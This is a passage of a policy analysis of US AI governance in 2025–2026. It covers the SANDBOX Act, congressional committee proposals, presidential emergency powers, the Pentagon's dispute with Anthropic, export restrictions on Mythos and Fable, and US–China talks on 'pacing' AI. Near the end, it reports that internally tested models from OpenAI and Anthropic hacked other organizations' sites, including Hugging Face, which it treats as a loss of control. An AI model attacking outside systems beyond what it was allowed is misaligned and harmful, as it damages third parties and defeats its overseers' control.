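Congress could stop applying federal rules to AI as well as state laws. In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies ask for relief from federal rules. A regulatory sandbox is a program in which companies test new products under relaxed rules while officials watch the results. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016, and more than 50 jurisdictions have followed, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025).

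Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, by a law firm, and Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* describe how Cruz's version would work:

1. A company or any other person applies to the director of OSTP, the White House science office, to waive or change a specific federal regulation or piece of guidance. The director can also start an application.
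2. The director consults the agencies responsible for that rule.
3. If the application succeeds, the waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it up to four times, for ten years in total.
4. The program ends 12 years after the bill becomes law, unless Congress renews it.

Companies would have to agree to measures that limit risks to consumers and safety. They would have 72 hours to report incidents that harm health or safety, cause economic damage, or involve unfair or deceptive practices, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. Congress would receive a list of rules to consider for repeal every year.

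The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) covers a very wide range of rules. It takes its definition of "agency" from the main federal law on how agencies make rules, which includes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. Biden had left those regulators out of his AI order. A Lawfare analysis warned that the bill could change how the government regulates matters as ordinary as credit decisions.

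For example, a bank that uses AI to reject loan applications could ask to be excused from the CFPB's rules on how to give applicants reasons, though a waiver should not affect its statutory duty to give them. If its software then wrongly rejected people, the bank might not have to report this as economic damage because, as LegisLetter notes, the bill defines that risk narrowly as likely physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. The bank would have to report the errors only if they counted as another kind of incident, such as an unfair practice.

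In September 2026, Alvarez and Conner attacked the bill in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, calling it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" that uses innovation as a cover. The bill directly threatens the approach Conner had taken since 2023, which was for agencies to apply existing rules to companies that use AI. Cruz's bill would let those companies request exemptions from those rules.

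Cruz presents the bill as a way to fix rules that hinder useful products. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he proposed giving developers room to test and launch AI without "outdated or inflexible federal rules". He said a sandbox gives entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete" within guardrails for safety and accountability, IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership* reported. Trump's AI Action Plan had also endorsed sandboxes.

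His case is strongest for rules written without software in mind. If a regulation requires a person to inspect equipment by eye, a two-year trial could show whether a camera and an AI system find more faults. The agency would then have evidence for changing the rule.

CAP's word "unprecedented" fairly describes the bill's breadth, though it is wrong if it refers to sandboxes in general. Britain's financial regulator ran its sandbox within its own field, while Cruz's bill would have one White House office take applications about rules from across the federal government, including rules on subjects its staff may know little about. The National Taxpayers Union, which favors sandboxes, also wanted a better design.

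### A committee on automated AI research

In late 2026 CAP asked Congress to prepare for the danger of AI systems that do the research needed to build better AI systems. If AI could do most of this work, its abilities might improve faster than companies or governments could test them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, found good evidence of rapid progress toward full automation, but much less certainty about how much automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous that would be. The institute still recommended some preparation, and worried that a political backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

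The Center for American Progress (CAP) argued in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that such a committee is the best way to get Congress to act. A joint select committee is temporary, has members from both the House and the Senate, and can work across the boundaries of permanent committees, which often compete for control of a subject such as AI.

The power of a committee on AI depends on the terms Congress gives it. In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee to reduce the federal deficit and guaranteed that both chambers would vote on its plan without amendments. The members could not agree on a plan, so neither chamber voted. A committee on AI could fail in the same way, even with strong powers.

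In October, Zoë Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) proposed a different body, a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector. The month before, Baird had co-written two CAP publications on companies' use of personal data to set prices. She argued that leaders of the main AI companies were themselves asking for regulation, which should end the debate about whether government needs to act. Congress still had to decide what the government's role should be, and she thought it was unprepared to do so. She also called for some steps right away, without waiting for the commission, including placing independent reviewers inside AI companies.

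Baird's precedents include the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. It published its report in July 2004, and Congress passed a major reform of the intelligence agencies that December. A commission can include engineers and other experts as members, while a congressional committee could only call them as witnesses. CAP's committee would consist of members of Congress, who, unlike commissioners, can vote on a bill and would have a stake in passing one they had written.

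Either body would report to a Congress still divided over AI policy. After the November elections, Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) described two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans to restrain large technology companies and slow AI development, or more pragmatic members of both parties could work together to speed up AI adoption. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) pointed out that any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. He saw this as a chance for a modest law. Supporters of the much larger law that Shahi and Conner described in 2023 would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

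## Presidential control over frontier models, and how Conner weighs safety against other harms

In 2026 the Trump administration forced one company to withdraw its most capable AI models and asked another to limit a release, although Congress had never passed a law on who may release an AI model. Conner has criticized both actions, but he thinks a president should have some power to act against a dangerous model. He and CAP had been writing about emergency powers since 2023.

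### What a president could already do to an AI model

As a small part of the plan in his April 2023 report, Conner asked the government to prepare for "potentially existential threats" from AI. The June 2024 chapter he co-wrote on the White House discussed laws a president might use in a crisis, including the Defense Production Act and emergency powers.

The Defense Production Act lets a president make companies put government orders first, direct the supply of scarce goods and services, and collect information about an industry. Biden used only the last of these powers for his reporting rule. A president could also use the act to give a security agency first claim on computing power or a model. It is much less clear that he could use it to keep a model off the market, since Congress wrote the act mainly to get things produced.

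The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He could use that power to cut off a model's foreign customers, but not to stop an American company from selling to Americans. The act also exempts informational materials, an exemption that helped TikTok defeat Trump's 2020 attempt to ban it.

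The bluntest power comes from the Communications Act, which lets a president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of war. It is unclear whether a data center counts as such a facility.

None of these laws clearly covers a dangerous model that an American company sells to Americans in peacetime. In 2023, Shahi and Conner asked Congress to fill that gap and suggested a power to remove a system from interstate commerce.

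### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the AI company Anthropic remove safety limits on its model, Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up all the restrictions in its contract except those against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Conner described what followed in a March 21 essay for The UnPopulist, *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if the company refused the new terms, the department would either label it a "supply chain risk" and remove its products from military networks, or use the Defense Production Act to make it keep supplying them. Conner noted that the two threats were contradictory, because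 the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second implied that losing access to it would.

On February 27 Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which could have cut the company off from its cloud providers. The formal notice that followed covered only Defense Department contracts. Anthropic sued, and a court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions, according to the digital rights group EFF.

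Conner thought the administration could have just canceled the contract, but he did not think Anthropic's restrictions were a good way to control the military. He called contract terms "at best a flawed approach", which companies relied on because no law directly limited the government's use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. He wanted Congress to legislate on both, either when it renewed Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, or in the annual defense bill. His first call for Congress to act came in a March 4 article for the Center for American Progress. In October his colleague Allison McManus was still asking, in another Center publication, for limits on military AI in the defense bill.

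By the time the administration acted against Anthropic again in June, Conner already had reason to doubt its motives.

### From voluntary review to export controls

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409. The newsletter article *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains the order's main mechanism. National security agencies build a classified test of how well models can hack. A developer can then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

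An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which the forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called longer than a product cycle. The final order also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reported. The Brennan Center (2026) explained that Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5.

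The order came in an "is-informed letter", a private notice that tells one company it needs a license for a particular export. Chris McGuire, a technology policy analyst, told ChinaTalk that the order also restricted access by foreign nationals inside the United States. Under export law, giving them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export". A company that sells access online usually does not know its customers' citizenship, and Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days, until public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). CEPA reported that the White House called the bans "a last resort".

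By restricting foreigners, Commerce also took an American product away from Americans, and so got around the gap in the president's emergency powers.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the limited release instead of the open launch the company had planned. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release.

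That month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had also begun deciding which organizations could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

Officials finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026) described it in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, citing people familiar with the matter. The framework asks developers to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability for testing before release. Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, are exempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta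 and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

### Conner's case that this is licensing

On August 6, 2026, Conner set out his argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote alone. The administration now determines the standards a frontier model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. He argued that these powers together amount to licensing, even though none of them does alone. He considered the Biden AI order's two demands on companies small in comparison.

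Conner's argument depends on the connection between the two companies' cases. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce forced its rival's models offline, and he took this as proof that companies can no longer refuse a government request. He could not show why OpenAI agreed, and the company may have shared the government's concerns. But industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterward, which is good evidence that companies do not regard the review as optional.

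A licensing law would normally include published standards, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. Companies now have to satisfy officials with no public version of any of these, so the arrangement is in some respects harsher than ordinary licensing. It is also narrower, because a developer can avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, even though nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

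Conner worries most that an administration could abuse its control over frontier models. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. A president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The administration could also demand changes to what a model will say. Conner did not claim that any of this had happened, but the public would have trouble finding out if it did.

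In October, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the unpublished framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an ally would need the U.S. government's permission to test an American model before release.

### Wanting the power but not this use of it

Conner conceded in August that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done much the same. He wanted Congress to hold hearings and then write a law with clear requirements for frontier models. The law might also let a president restrict a model temporarily. The president would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Conner wanted these safeguards to apply no matter which law a president used to restrict a model.

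In 2023, Conner and Shahi already wanted quick review by Congress and the courts, so Conner did not invent the conditions to use against Trump.

The June 12 order did not meet them. Commerce sent it privately. Anthropic would also have had trouble challenging it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA is the usual basis for suing an agency, and is the law the Supreme Court interpreted in *Loper Bright*. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but these are harder to win. Congress had no fast procedure for reversing the order and would have needed to pass a new law, probably over a veto.

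Conner is less consistent when he objects that Trump acted without "explicit statutory authority from Congress". In 2023 and 2024 he had urged Biden's agencies to find new uses for old laws, and Commerce's letter was a new use of an old law. He could answer that a rule on lenders or nursing homes goes through public comment and ordinary court review, while a private letter does not. That distinction applies to most of CAP's 2024 proposals, but not to the emergency powers CAP discussed a few months before Trump won the election. Those powers let a president act first and justify it later.

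Conner opposes letting a president create a licensing system for AI and run it in secret. He does not oppose licensing in general, since he and Shahi had asked Congress to require it for the riskiest uses of AI.

As in 2023, he did not specify the time limit or the standard of evidence. Disclosure could also be dangerous if hackers learned from it what a model could do before anyone had fixed the problem. A judge could review that evidence in private, as courts do with classified material, and the public could learn the details later.

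### Those who want less control, and those who want more

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, reached the same conclusion before Conner. When Trump signed the June 2 order, Ball called it a de facto system of involuntary licensing, and he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes had proved him right. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also described the Fable order as mandatory preclearance, applied with even less process than the voluntary review.

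These critics and Conner agree on what happened but would fix it differently. Someone who rejects licensing would want the government to stop deciding when companies can release models, while Conner would give a president that power by law, with limits.

Another objection to the Fable order, from an analysis in Lawfare, is that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. If the danger was real, the order was too narrow, and if not, it was at best an overreaction and at worst another attack on Anthropic. A published standard would help, because anyone could check whether officials had applied it to every company.

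The center-left think tank Third Way wants compulsory testing. Its *Check Before Launch* argues that the United States should vet its most powerful AI models before they reach the public, as it does with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants mandatory vetting.

The comparison works for medicines, which need government approval before sale, but less well for cars. US carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards, and regulators can order a recall if one does not. Conner's temporary power resembles a recall more than a drug approval. Using it would be too late if a model had already helped someone carry out an attack, or if its weights were already public. Mandatory testing could catch the danger earlier, but it would also delay harmless models and make the testing agency very powerful. Conner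 has asked for "clear processes, requirements, and safeguards" without saying whether every frontier model should have to pass a government test before release.

Rasser wanted a standard process for evaluating models, and he wanted remedies to be proportionate to the problem. For example, a company might fix a specific weakness or limit one risky function while the rest of the model stayed available. This would make the presidential power Conner discusses easier to use responsibly, since a president would have options besides doing nothing or taking a model offline.

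### From rejecting a pause to pacing the frontier

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In his report the following month, Conner rejected a pause and concentrated on civil rights, jobs and the government's use of AI. In September 2026 he joined two of CAP's foreign policy specialists, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, in urging the United States and China to discuss slowing AI development.

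Their Center for American Progress report, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), took its central term, "pacing," from a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. The term means moderating the speed of AI development so that people can keep models under control. The Institute for Progress found three claims in the statement: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and governments should build the option to slow it.

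Conner and his co-authors also cited more direct evidence from July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organizations' sites. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies paused training, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. The report argued that control methods needed more time to catch up, and that no company or country would slow down alone while its rivals kept going.

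The authors proposed five results for talks between the two governments that month:

1. A "red phone" for urgent warnings about AI safety.
2. A shared definition, narrow at first, of a "genuine security threat" from AI that would justify slowing down.
3. A working group on testing and restrictions, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A commitment to publish research on alignment and control, which aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and keep them under human authority.
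5. A joint statement by Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

They argued that the two countries needed a common interest more than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. They thought the party probably worried less about Chinese labs, which it believes it can control, than about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors. They took the wording of their second proposal from Chinese state television, which had proposed separating genuine security threats from technological competition.

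The weakest part is the step from talks to a slowdown, because the report does not say how governments would measure the speed of development, who would have to slow down or how either side would detect cheating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, had already said that "we can't pause" because China would not. The authors hoped Chinese cooperation might change his mind. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* gives reasons to doubt that China would cooperate. Beijing may see such a deal as a hidden attempt to contain its rise, and it is reluctant to accept the transparency that arms control requires.

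The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered it far more important for each country to get better at building AI safely than for the two to agree on the same measures. It recommended limited sharing of information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. This recommendation supports the red phone and some of the proposed research sharing, neither of which requires anyone to slow down.

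Sharing research also has a commercial downside that the report understates. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, although the report states that better alignment and control are not a long-term competitive advantage. Training models on human feedback, for example, began as alignment research and helped turn them into commercial chatbots. The United States might still choose to publish such work, since a Chinese model that escaped control could harm Americans, but it would be giving away something of commercial value.

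The September summit did not produce what the authors wanted. In an October 1 scorecard for the Center for American Progress, Fritz and Michael Clark wrote that Trump had failed to secure a meaningful win on AI.

### Safety and other harms

In 2023, Conner treated loss of control as one item in a long plan. He now calls it potentially existential and wants presidents to discuss it, but he has not endorsed a pause. The September report says that neither government has to agree to one, but that both must have real options if human control begins to fail.

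People who put catastrophic risk first often want to go further. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), which opposes slowing development, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone. For someone who accepts that estimate, a working group and a hotline are a very small response. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading progressive, has called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

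Other critics on the left have seen the focus on catastrophe as a distraction. When the 2023 pause letter came out, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that it drew attention to imaginary future systems and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. On this view, regulators should hold companies responsible for present harms, and talk of an all-powerful AI makes that harder because it puts the blame on the technology.

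The July hacking incidents weaken this argument, because loss of control has now harmed a real organization. But they don't weaken its point about attention, because a congressional committee that spends a year on automated AI research, as CAP wants, has less time for wages or hiring software.

Conner has tried to pursue both. In his August article for the Center for American Progress, he also asked Congress to prohibit the most harmful uses of AI and deal with job losses, and warned that frontier rules alone would not overcome public distrust. Twelve days after the pacing report came out, he and Alvarez published an attack on the SANDBOX Act, which concerns ordinary rules for consumers and workers. He does not appear to have said which he would put first if Congress would pass only one law.
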